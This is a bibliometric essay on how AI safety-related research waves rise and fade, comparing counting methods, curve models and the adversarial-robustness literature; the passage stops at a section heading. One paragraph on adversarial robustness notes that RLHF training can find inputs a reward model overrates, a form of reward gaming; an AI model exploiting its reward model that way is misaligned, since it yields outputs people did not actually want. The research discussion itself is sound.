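# How machine-learning research waves rise and fade, and what that predicts for preference alignment

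## The four waves and how papers are counted

A research wave is a rapid rise in papers on one problem or method, followed by a plateau, a decline, a revival or absorption. Absorption means that the methods become ordinary practice and papers stop using the wave's name. Researchers have justified four recent waves in machine learning partly on the grounds of AI safety. Adversarial robustness, fairness and explainability each grew within a few years from a handful of papers into a large academic literature. Preference alignment has surged in the same way since 2022.

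Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make models withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013 in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They changed photographs by amounts too small to see, and image classifiers that had labelled the originals correctly mislabelled the altered copies. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a one-step method for making such inputs, which let almost anyone run the experiment, and from about 2017 papers came in large numbers. The immediate safety concern was that a few stickers on a stop sign might fool a driverless car. The longer-term concern was that a classifier fooled by such a tiny change has presumably not learned the concept its designers had in mind, which is a bad sign for any more powerful system trained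 the same way.

Fairness research asks whether a model's decisions or mistakes fall unequally on different people. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues proposed an early formal definition, roughly that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. The topic reached the public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on a risk score that American courts used. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, first met in 2018 under an earlier name. This research was connected to safety because it studied harm that systems in use were already causing.

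Explainability covers methods for helping people understand why a model produced an output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, became the template for later work. It perturbs an input many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results to show users which words or image regions mattered most. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a funding programme for explainable AI at about the same time. The safety argument for explainability was that people cannot check or correct a decision if they cannot see the reasons for it.

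Preference alignment means training a model to produce outputs that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues laid the groundwork in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained the robot to score well on the reward model. In 2022 OpenAI used this method, by then called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), to make language models follow instructions. At the end of that year it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues simplified the method with DPO (direct preference optimization), which suits small academic groups because it trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Of the four waves, preference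 alignment is arguably the most directly relevant to safety, since the 2017 work was about goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down. It also has the most obvious commercial use, because the same training makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to.

The history of the older waves bears on whether preference alignment follows their curves and on how a literature's safety relevance changes as it matures. Safety relevance here means the extent to which progress on the literature's problem would reduce serious failures of current or expected AI systems. Both questions require measuring how big a wave was in a given year, which is harder than it sounds.

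### Count and share

A topic's count is the number of papers on it in a period. Its share is that count divided by the total number of papers in the same venue or archive in the same period. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers one year, 50 of them on some topic, and four years later accepts 3,000, with 100 on the topic. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen from 5% to 3.3% because the total has tripled. In general, the share's growth factor is the topic's growth factor divided by the total's (here 2 ÷ 3), so a topic can grow quickly and still lose share.

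Machine learning has grown so fast that a topic's paper count can rise steeply while its share of all papers barely changes. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 accepted papers from five large conferences. The yearly total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Over the same period, the count for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, rose almost ninefold, from about 138 papers to about 1,202, but its share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

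The count is a rough guide to how much work exists on a topic, and the share is a rough guide to how much of the field's attention the topic holds. A wave can therefore decline by one measure but not the other. By convention, a wave's peak is the period when its share is highest, and nobody can identify it until afterwards.

### Where counts come from

Most published counts begin with a keyword search of conference papers. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it catches papers that merely mention a word and misses papers that do the same work under another name. The count also depends on which keywords are chosen. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban count about 1,202 reinforcement learning papers when they include sub-topics such as offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and about 595 under the label "reinforcement learning" alone. These are 6% and 3% of the same 19,800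 papers. The gap is wider for language models, with 3,720 papers whose extracted keywords contain the phrase "language model" and 1,296 under the single label "large language models".

Relabelling, a change in what a topic's name covers or in what people call the same work, also changes paper counts without any change in research effort. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, the topic "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 and then disappeared because authors, who were still studying these models, had begun to call them "large language models".

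Having a language model assign the labels should help, since it can judge a paper by its subject rather than its wording, but the remaining errors are harder to see. The labels depend on the model and the prompt, next year's model may label the same papers differently, and few people will recheck thousands of labels by hand. Statistical topic models, an older way of sorting papers by machine, have a related problem. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), a study of machine-learning papers from 1987 to 2018, named its topics by hand and warned that the topics may cover more than their short names suggest. It also noted that yearly totals depend on how many venues published that year.

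A specialist who maintains a list by reading new papers as they appear can better judge which ones to include. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini, for example, keeps a running list of adversarial-example papers posted to arXiv, the open archive where machine-learning researchers share much of their work. But such a list depends on one person, who may change their criteria or stop updating it.

The subject tags that authors choose on the archive already sort papers by discipline, but a topic can span several disciplines. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), adversarial attacks on deep learning systems appear under cryptography and security, along with software vulnerabilities and authentication. A count that used only the machine-learning tag would miss such papers unless their authors had also chosen that tag.

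### The Stanford AI Index

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes a yearly compendium of statistics, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows how these errors combine in practice. The report counts papers on "responsible AI" accepted at four general conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and two specialised ones (FAccT, and AIES, which deals with AI ethics and society). The count rose every year, from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. At the general conferences, such papers made up between 7.6% and 8.0% of the total in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI calls flat since 2019. The count could rise while the share stayed flat because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together grew about 4.6-fold over those years on Khanbayov and Kurban's figures, about as much as the responsible-AI count.

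The index divides responsible AI into four categories: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. A paper can be counted in more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than the number of papers, by about 5% in 2019 (347 against 329) and by 15% in 2025 (1,756 against 1,521). Summing the categories therefore slightly overstates growth in the total number of papers.

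Stanford HAI prints the full keyword list in an appendix. The fairness terms are mostly predictable, such as "algorithmic fairness", "bias mitigation" and "group fairness", but they also include "discrimination" and "justice". The transparency terms include "explainability", "interpretability" and "xAI", but also "causality" and "causal reasoning", which have a large literature that is often unrelated to explaining models. The security terms include "adversarial attack", "adversarial learning" and "red teaming", as well as "attacks", "safety" and "security" on their own. "Audits" is a security term and "audit" is a transparency term, so a single paper on auditing can easily count in both categories.

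The keyword list has no term for robustness, alignment, human feedback, preferences or reward models. The AI Index therefore counts a paper on RLHF only if it uses another keyword, most likely "safety". The index provides usable series for fairness and explainability, but none for preference alignment. Its series for adversarial robustness is less precise because that topic shares a category with fraud detection and cybersecurity.

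The specialised conferences give a rough idea of how much the keywords miss. In 2025, only 67% of FAccT papers and 55% of AIES papers counted as responsible AI. Some of the others no doubt cover topics outside the four categories, such as labour or the environment, but it is unlikely that nearly half the papers at AIES, a conference on AI ethics, have no bearing on responsible AI.

The previous year's edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), used the same keywords and found the same total for 2024, 1,278 papers. But it attributes 669 of those papers to the United States and 268 to China, while the 2026 edition attributes 788 and 322. Neither edition explains the difference. In both, the top ten countries' counts for the latest year add up to more than the total, so a paper with authors in several countries is evidently counted once for each country. A new rule for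 reading affiliations could therefore change the national figures without changing the total. The 2026 edition also shows the United States falling to 394 papers in 2025 and China rising to 812, a one-year reversal so large that it should be doubted until someone reproduces it.

The editions also give different impressions of the share. Reuel reports that between 2023 and 2024, responsible-AI papers fell from 13.8% to 9.0% of the total at NeurIPS but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML, which publishes much the same kind of work. "Flat" may fairly describe the general conferences' share if only the first and last years are compared, but the share changed a lot in between.

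The last point in the series may also not be comparable with the earlier ones. For the 2025 edition, people checked every paper that the keywords turned up. For the 2026 edition, they checked only the papers with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model judged the rest from title and abstract. The totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the two editions, which suggests that Stanford HAI kept its old figures and applied the new procedure to 2025 alone. If so, the counts behind the 19% rise from 2024 to 2025 come from two different filters. Shares fell at five of the six conferences in that same year, including from 13% to 8% at AAAI and from 63% to 55% at AIES. Interest may have declined, but a stricter filter would produce the same pattern, and a real decline in ethics papers would be surprising at AIES, which is an ethics conference.

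None of this casts doubt on the long trend, since no plausible change of filter would explain a rise from 329 papers to 1,521. But it makes a shift of a few percentage points at one conference in one year very weak evidence that a wave is changing direction.

### Counting papers that AI helps to write

These errors were all present when a paper took months of work. That time is now falling quickly, so paper counts are becoming a less reliable guide to how many people are working on a topic.

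The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* gives about 800 submissions for the 2025 and 2026 editions. The wording is loose, but it must mean about 800 each year, because the committee cites growth of 50% and 66% at two sister conferences and calls 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable expectation for 2027. In November 2026 STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, above that range and roughly twice the usual number, even though the new rules allow each author at most five.

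The same document gives submission figures for ICLR, one of the conferences in the AI Index: 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR accepted 3,703 papers in 2025. If it accepted the same fraction in 2027, it would take around 18,500, nearly as many as the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data accepted in total in 2025. Every topic's count at ICLR could then grow fivefold in two years without any topic gaining share.

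How much the flood of papers raises a count depends on the venue. A conference that accepts a fixed number of papers will reject more, and its count will barely change. An open archive such as arXiv has no such limit. STOC now requires authors to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline, which will add papers that some authors would once have held back until acceptance.

Dividing by the total removes inflation that all topics share, but not inflation that differs between them. An AI agent can run a whole preference-tuning experiment on rented computers, while a study that interviews people whose benefits an algorithm cut off is still limited by how fast the interviews can be done. If automation helps the first kind of work more, preference alignment will gain share and fairness will lose it, even if researchers' priorities stay the same. Conference rules can also affect the counts.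 FAccT prohibited text from language models in its 2026 papers, but *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may use it for 2027 if they disclose it, so a jump in fairness papers that year could come from the rule change alone. Counts up to 2025 are safer for comparing the four waves, although chatbots were already helping some authors by then.

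## Three models of how research topics rise and fall

Several groups have looked for a general pattern in how research topics gain and lose share. Their estimates of how long a decline takes range from years to a single month, partly because they define a topic very differently.

### A fast rise and a slow fall

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) looks for one curve that fits the history of any field. It uses the 1,456,403 papers posted to arXiv by 2018 and treats each of the 175 subject tags as a field. Because arXiv doubles in size about every six years, the study measures each tag by its share of all arXiv papers in each year.

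They chose the Gumbel curve, which statisticians developed for extreme values such as the highest flood of the year. It rises faster than it falls. Similar lopsided curves describe the incubation of diseases, and Singh and colleagues supposed that ideas spread among researchers in a comparable way. If t is the number of years since a field's first paper, its share follows

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−z) · e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β.

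The location parameter α is the time of the peak. The width parameter β sets how wide the curve is, and z is the time before or after the peak, measured in units of β. A small β means a quick rise and fall, as with the arXiv tag for the pricing of securities, while a large β means a slow rise and fall, as with materials science. The area under the curve is always 1, so the formula describes the shape of a field's history but not its size.

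The formula implies that most of a field's history comes after its peak. The share of the area under the curve up to any moment is e^(−e^(−z)). At the peak z is 0, so the share is e^(−1), or about 37%, which leaves about 63% for the decline.

It also gives the speed of the rise and the fall. The height at the peak is 1/(eβ). Setting G(t) to half of that, and writing y for e^(−z), gives y · e^(−y) = 1/(2e). This has two solutions, y ≈ 2.68 and y ≈ 0.232, which correspond to z ≈ −0.99 and z ≈ 1.46. The climb from half the peak to the peak takes about 0.99 widths, and the fall back to half takes about 1.46, which is roughly 50% longer. For a field with a width of four years, the climb takes 3.9 years and the fall takes 5.8.

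All of this concerns a topic's share of papers, but the number of papers on the topic can keep rising after its share peaks. Long after the peak, a Gumbel share shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every β years. If the total number of papers grows by that factor in less than β years, the topic's count never falls. The total on arXiv takes about 8.6 years to grow that much, so the count for a topic with a width (β) of four years would peak there about two and a half years after its share. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data have grown by about 30% a year, which multiplies the total by e in 3.8 years. At that rate, the same topic's count would keep rising indefinitely as its share shrank. A rising count is therefore poor evidence that a wave has yet to peak.

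### How well the curve fits

Of the 175 fields, 72 met the study's conditions for inclusion, and 66 of those passed a lenient test of fit. Singh and colleagues compared the running total of each field's share with the running total that the curve predicts, and accepted gaps of up to 0.3 if the difference was not statistically significant. With at most 33 yearly data points per field, only a gross mismatch would fail. Better evidence comes from plotting all 72 fields on a common timescale, with time measured from each field's own peak in units of its own width. The points lie close to a single curve, and the Gumbel curve matches the early and late years better than a symmetrical bell curve does.

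Singh and colleagues also divided each field's life into five stages. Creation lasts until 2.5% of the area has passed, adoption until 16%, the peak stage until 50% and early decay until 84%, and late decay is the rest. They then compared the papers from each stage:

- The average number of authors rose from 2 at creation to 4.5 in late decay.
- The average number of subject tags on a paper, a rough measure of interdisciplinarity, fell from 2.36 to 2.05. Authors at the creation stage had posted papers in 16.9 fields over their careers, compared with 7.9 for authors in late decay.
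- Citations from other arXiv papers were highest for papers from the adoption stage, before the field had peaked. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only the first five years of citations.

The journal version by Singh and colleagues (2022) added a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Disruption was highest when a topic was created and then fell steadily.

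Late stages also tend to fall in later calendar years, and science as a whole has changed, which complicates these comparisons. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports that the average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021, almost the same increase, measured by year instead of stage. Singh and colleagues compared their results with a baseline in which they shuffled each field's papers across its lifetime, but this does not separate a field's age from the date. The growth in team size may therefore be weak evidence about how fields age. The early peak in citations is harder to explain this way, since it remains when every paper has the same five years to collect citations.

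### Fields that could not enter the sample

To enter the sample, a field needed at least ten years of activity and a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. These conditions are sensible for fitting a curve with one hump, but they exclude fields whose share was still rising in 2018 and fields that faded and then revived. All 72 fields in the sample had passed their highest share by 2015. The study can therefore show what a decline typically looks like, but not that every field declines. The 66 good fits are only 38% of the 175 fields.

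Some of the declines may not reflect a loss of interest either. arXiv began as a physics archive, and computer scientists joined in large numbers later. Their papers lowered every physics tag's share of all papers, even where physicists were posting as many as before. This problem is smaller for a fixed set of machine-learning conferences, although they have also widened their scope.

Zhou and colleagues provide a useful check because they did not require each topic to have a single peak. They used a statistical topic model to sort 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, then grouped the topics by how their shares had moved. They classed 45 as rising, 71 as stable and 34, fewer than a quarter, as declining. The grouping is crude, since a topic that rose and fell within the three decades still had to go into one of the three groups. Relabelling can also look like decline. The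 multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, was the largest topic of the early 1990s and gradually lost its lead. But it was the forerunner of the deep neural networks whose share rose sharply after 2012, so some of that work carried on under a new name.

The Gumbel curve is therefore a reasonable guess at the shape of any decline in the four AI safety waves, but it is not evidence that a decline will come.

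### Sudden surges and an early-warning test

Khanbayov and Kurban focused on how topics rise. After merging variants of the same keyword, they found that some topics stayed marginal for years and then surged at several conferences within one to three years. They call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, went from almost no papers before 2021 to about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew every year without a sudden jump.

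A surge like this is compatible with a Gumbel curve, which starts very steeply. The share grows about 39-fold between two widths and one width before the peak, then only doubles over the next width. A topic with a width of two years would therefore seem to appear suddenly.

Diffusion models may already have passed their peak. Dividing Khanbayov and Kurban's counts by the conference totals gives a share of 6.2% in 2023, 11.8% in 2024 and 10.6% in 2025. But the count still rose by almost a quarter in 2025, and one year's drop in share does not establish a decline.

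Khanbayov and Kurban then asked whether a surge can be spotted before it happens. Their test flags a topic that meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It has appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It has between 5 and 300 papers a year, enough to rule out a stray keyword but too few for an established topic.

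They set the thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021, applied the test to 223 topics as of 2022, and checked which ones "exploded", meaning that the yearly count at least tripled at some point between 2023 and 2025. Thirty topics did, a base rate of 13.5%. The test had flagged 71 topics, of which 19 exploded (27% precision). Those 19 were 63% of all the topics that exploded (the test's recall). Only 7% of the unflagged topics exploded.

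So a flag is informative, but nearly three out of four flags were false alarms. Many of the false alarms were topics that grew quickly up to 2022 and then slowed, such as federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data. The 11 misses include interpretability, whose count rose 4.4-fold. The test missed it because the first condition excludes topics that have been around for too long, so the test cannot detect a revival.

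The scoring also has two problems. Khanbayov and Kurban present the tripling rule as independent of the field's overall growth, but it uses paper counts, and the conferences accepted about 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic could triple over those years by raising its share of papers by only about a third. The trial was also less blind than it appears. The thresholds may rest on early data alone, but five past surges inspired the choice of the four conditions, and one of those surges, 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of representing scenes), emerged as a topic only in 2024, during the test years.

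A fairer trial of the test is under way with the 126 topics that met all four conditions in 2025. If the precision holds, about 34 of them will triple by 2028. The test predicts only surges, so even perfect results would not show what happens to those topics afterwards.

### A half-life of one month

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did measure declines, and found them extremely fast. Its system, also called Paper Espresso, summarises papers from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a feed where users vote for new arXiv papers that interest them. The feed covers about 2% to 3% of arXiv. Between May 2023 and April 2026 the system processed 13,388 papers, and a language model gave each one about three free-form topic labels. A topic's share for a month is its number of papers divided by the total number of labels assigned that month.

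Du and colleagues concluded that AI topics "peak slowly but fade fast". They studied every topic with at least 15 papers and four active months. The median time from a topic's first appearance to its highest monthly share was 8 months, and the median time from that peak to half that share was 1 month.

This is the reverse of the Gumbel pattern, in which the fall is slower than the rise. The definitions explain only part of the gap, since the rise is measured from a topic's first paper but the fall only to the halfway mark. If a topic's first paper corresponds to the 2.5% point on a Gumbel curve, it comes about 1.3 widths before the peak. A rise of 8 months then implies a width of about 6 months, and the share should take around 9 months to halve.

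The more likely explanation is noise. The highest month in an erratic series is usually one in which the topic was popular and also had good luck, so it overstates the true peak. The next month's luck is likely to be ordinary, so the topic's share drops even if nobody has lost interest.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that a topic has no trend and averages one paper a month, with papers arriving at random. Over 35 months, its best month will typically contain three or four papers, and the chance that the next month has half as many or fewer is more than 80%. For a topic that averages five papers a month, the chance is still about 60%. In both cases the median half-life is one month, even though the topic's popularity never changed. The median reaches two months only when the topic averages around seven or eight papers a month.

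Most of the topics in *Paper Espresso* are probably small enough for this to matter. The system produced 6,673 different labels and gave each paper about three, an average of six papers per label over the whole period. A topic can qualify with 15 papers, which is fewer than one every two months. *The General Growth Tendency* (2022), a study of publication trends in the life sciences, warns that random changes cause large swings in any topic with fewer than 50 papers a year, or about four a month.

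The larger topics in the same data also seem to last longer. Reinforcement learning, with 1,268 papers, surged in mid-2025. Du and colleagues still placed it at its peak in the spring of 2026, meaning that its average over the last three months was above 65% of its best month. If topics generally lost half their share in a month, reinforcement learning should have left that category long before.

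A median half-life of one month is what chance alone would produce, so it isn't evidence that small topics decline rapidly. Counting papers by quarter or year, or fitting a smooth curve before looking for the peak, would give a more believable figure. This doesn't prove that small topics last, and particular methods can go out of fashion quickly. Within about a year, GRPO, a newer training algorithm, replaced RLHF as the method that reinforcement-learning papers mentioned most often.

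The studies also differ enormously in the breadth of their topics:

| Study | What counts as a topic | Typical size | Interval | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | arXiv subject tag | Over 8,000 papers on average | Year | 66 of 72 single-peaked fields fit a curve with a slow fall |
| Zhou and colleagues | Group of papers with similar vocabulary | About 3,300 papers on average | Year | 34 of 150 topics declining |
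| Khanbayov and Kurban | Conference keyword | At least 10 papers in 2022 | Year | 30 of 223 topics tripled |
| Du and colleagues | Label in a language model's own words | About 6 papers on average | Month | Median half-life of one month |

Broad topics change slowly because they contain many narrower ones, and gains in one can offset losses in another. At the computer-vision conference CVPR, the number of papers on neural radiance fields, a method for reconstructing 3D scenes, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then fell as 3D Gaussian splatting became popular. A count of all 3D-reconstruction papers would have hidden this shift because it includes both methods.

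Even when topics are equally broad, the choice of labels can reverse a result. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares each topic's paper count in 2019–2021 with its count in 2022–2024, and lists graph learning among the five topics that declined most. Khanbayov and Kurban, using keywords from a partly different period, found steady growth in graph neural networks, the main method in that area.

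Adversarial robustness, fairness, explainability and preference alignment are narrower than most arXiv tags but much broader than a typical *Paper Espresso* label. Random variation matters little for topics of that size if papers are counted yearly. A topic with 400 papers a year will vary by about 20 papers, or 5%, by chance alone.

### Why researchers join and leave

These curves describe what happens to a topic but not why researchers move between topics. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) asked 26 natural language processing researchers about this in interviews of about an hour each. The researchers described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, many people apply the new method to one task after another. They called this "following the bandwagon" and "picking the low-hanging fruit". They did not think highly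 of such work, but it is quick and likely to succeed, and the first paper to apply a method to a task often collects many citations. Some had done it early in their careers as insurance against riskier projects.

Eventually the easy results run out. Another successful application no longer surprises anyone, reviewers lose interest, and in a crowded area someone else may publish the same idea first. Researchers then turn to the method's flaws, including bias, poor interpretability and high cost, or look for a new method, which starts the cycle again.

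On this account, fairness and explainability are partly second-wave topics. They grow once the main method is established and its faults have become interesting, so their rise and fall depends on which method dominates as well as on their own progress. The account is plausible, but it rests on the memories of a small group in one field. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, when ChatGPT was upending that field, which may have made sudden change seem more normal than it is.

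Larger datasets broadly support the first half of the story. In *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2013) examined 315,082 physics papers and found that a field's chance of attracting a new paper rises with its size raised to a power between 0.52 and 0.87. A field ten times larger than another therefore attracts only about three to seven times as many new papers. This does not prove that fashion is the cause, since a large field also has more people already working in it, who will go on publishing whether or not it is fashionable.

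Money and career pressure are more direct evidence. In a survey of software-engineering researchers, *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), 58% felt pressure to link their research to generative AI or to collaborate with AI researchers. One respondent wrote that a funding proposal has to mention generative AI or "you're irrelevant". This pressure moves some people into a topic and leads others to add the fashionable term to work they were already doing, and both look the same in a keyword count.

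Leaving a research topic is harder than the idea of a bandwagon might suggest. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers' new papers were from their own earlier work, and found that impact drops steeply as the distance grows, which they call the "pivot penalty". According to Nature Asia, the data included 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. Moving may be especially unattractive for younger researchers. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more later on. This is only a correlation, though, and people may switch because a project has failed.

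If established researchers mostly stay where they are, newcomers probably explain why shares can change so fast. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 people publishing at ACL and related venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, and a new doctoral student can choose the latest topic without a pivot penalty. An older topic can then lose share without losing its people, because the next cohort goes elsewhere. Its count would hold steady or rise slowly, as is common in a fast-growing field. A one-month half-life is also hard to believe for anything larger than a niche, since few researchers could abandon a topic that quickly even if they wanted to.

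A topic can also stop making much progress while papers continue to arrive. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers rely on famous work to make sense of the rest, and new ideas compete so much that none gets enough attention to spread. Their data fit this argument. The ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger subjects, with a correlation between consecutive years of 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000. Over the same range, the proportion of new papers that disrupt earlier work, by a measure like the one Singh and colleagues used, falls from 49% to 13%.

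Size is only part of the explanation. In Chu and Evans's supplementary analysis, which compares each subject with itself and allows for the passage of time, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, well below the 0.49 in the simple comparison. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, and the subjects in the study are much larger than any of the four waves. Still, the result is a reason to track a wave's achievements separately from its number of papers, because the incentives that draw people into a crowded topic can keep them publishing there after important results become rare.

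## Adversarial robustness: steady output, slow progress

Adversarial robustness is the easiest of the four waves to follow because, for most of its history, researchers agreed on what the problem was and one of them kept a list of the papers. The number of papers has grown, but the problem is still hard.

By 2004, people were already studying how to get spam past filters, but the wave began with the altered photographs that Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024) gives the example of a model that classified a picture as a tabby cat with 88% confidence and an altered copy as guacamole with 99% confidence.

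### The worst-case problem

Researchers first had to decide which changes count as small. The usual rule lets an attacker change every pixel, but only up to a fixed limit. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move it by at most 8.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues wrote the training problem as one optimisation inside another:

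min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is a model with weights θ. The loss L is large when the model is wrong. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst change δ that moves no colour value by more than ε. The outer minimum selects the weights that make this loss smallest on average (E) over the training data. Ordinary training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

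Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates the solution. It runs a short search for a damaging change to each image, then updates the weights on the altered images. With ten search steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

Testing has the same difficulty. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers can only bound a model's worst-case failure rate. An attack gives the lower bound, and a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the prediction, gives the upper bound. If an attack fools a model on 30% of images and certificates cover 40%, the true failure rate is between 30% and 60%. A weak attack gives a smaller lower bound without making the model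 safer, so a bad defence can look good.

Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, listed practical attacks, worst-case attacks and general robustness as reasons to care about a model's worst-case behavior. Criminals have a motive to fool a malware detector, for example, and a model that withstands deliberate changes to its inputs may also cope better with accidental ones.

Alignment researchers had a further reason to care about adversarial robustness, because RLHF can amount to a search for outputs that its reward model overrates. If the reward model has adversarial examples, training may find them without any human attacker. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* rates this risk as high for RLHF, but only low to medium for training that imitates human examples. The ratings are subjective, though the mechanism is plausible.

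*Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* draws a broader analogy between robustness and alignment research. Both try to give a machine a human judgement that nobody can write down. The machine's judgement matches the human one very well on average, but it fails on inputs that would almost never occur by chance.

### The publication curve

Carlini's (2018) reading guide, last updated in November 2019, linked to a list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. In a July 2024 talk, he put the number at over 9,000 (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). The list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university has continued it with an automatic classifier, which had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

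| Period | Papers added | Average per month | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to July 2024 | 8,000 to 9,000 | 145 to 160 | Carlini |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | 3,700 to 4,700 | 270 to 340 | Carlini |
| Mid-September 2025 to May 2026 | 2,065 | 243 | Waseda classifier |
| June 2026 | 295 | 295 | Waseda classifier |
| July 2026 | 220 | 220 | Waseda classifier |
| August 2026 | 226 | 226 | Waseda classifier |

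The first two rows are ranges because Carlini's talk gives the total both as over 9,000 and as almost 10,000. On either figure, output was still accelerating in 2025, more than a decade after the discovery. The monthly rate in the second row is between 1.7 and 2.4 times the rate in the first. The midpoints of the two periods are about three years apart, and in that time a field growing by 30% a year would have become 2.1 times as large. Adversarial robustness therefore seems to have roughly kept its share of machine learning. This check is rough because it compares papers on arXiv with the growth of five conferences.

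The method of selecting papers changed after September 2025, exactly when the table appears to show a fall. Waseda University trained its classifier on the words in Carlini's entries. The classifier scores each new arXiv paper from 0% to 100%, and the list includes every paper that scores at least 40%. In testing it had an AUC of 0.998, which means that it would score a random paper from the original list above a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time.

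That is an excellent result, but it does not measure how many irrelevant papers pass the 40% cut-off. arXiv receives well over 20,000 papers a month, so if 0.5% of the irrelevant ones passed, they would add about 100 papers to a monthly total of around 240. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 226 papers for August 2026, 55 scored below 50%, and only 40 scored 90% or more. Some of the low-scoring papers are about ordinary network or hardware security.

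The classifier can also miss papers that Carlini would have included, because it learned its vocabulary from papers written before mid-September 2025 and researchers keep inventing terms. Adding 2,806 to 13,697 would therefore combine counts made by different methods, and the drop between the two series may be due entirely to that difference.

Comparisons within the new series are more reliable. The classifier found 243 papers a month up to May 2026 and 247 a month from June to August, which suggests a plateau. But a year is a short time, and arXiv submissions rise and fall with conference deadlines. If output has levelled off while the field keeps growing, adversarial robustness's share of the field's papers has begun to fall.

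One small part of the field may have levelled off earlier. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on attacks against models that work with tables of data, such as loan applications or records of network traffic. The number of papers per year rose from 2018 to a peak in 2021 and then stabilised. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that growing interest in large general-purpose models may have drawn researchers away. They could be right, but the review covers fewer than eight papers a year over seven years, so the peak could easily be chance.

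For comparison, Stanford's AI Index counted 162 conference papers in its security-and-safety category in 2019, then 168, 215, 285, 276, 521 and, in 2025, 641. The count roughly quadrupled, growing slightly less than NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR combined. The category's keywords are broad, so the count is only a loose proxy for adversarial robustness. The near-doubling from 2023 to 2024 probably reflects new work on chatbot safety more than renewed interest in altered photographs.

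### From photographs to agents

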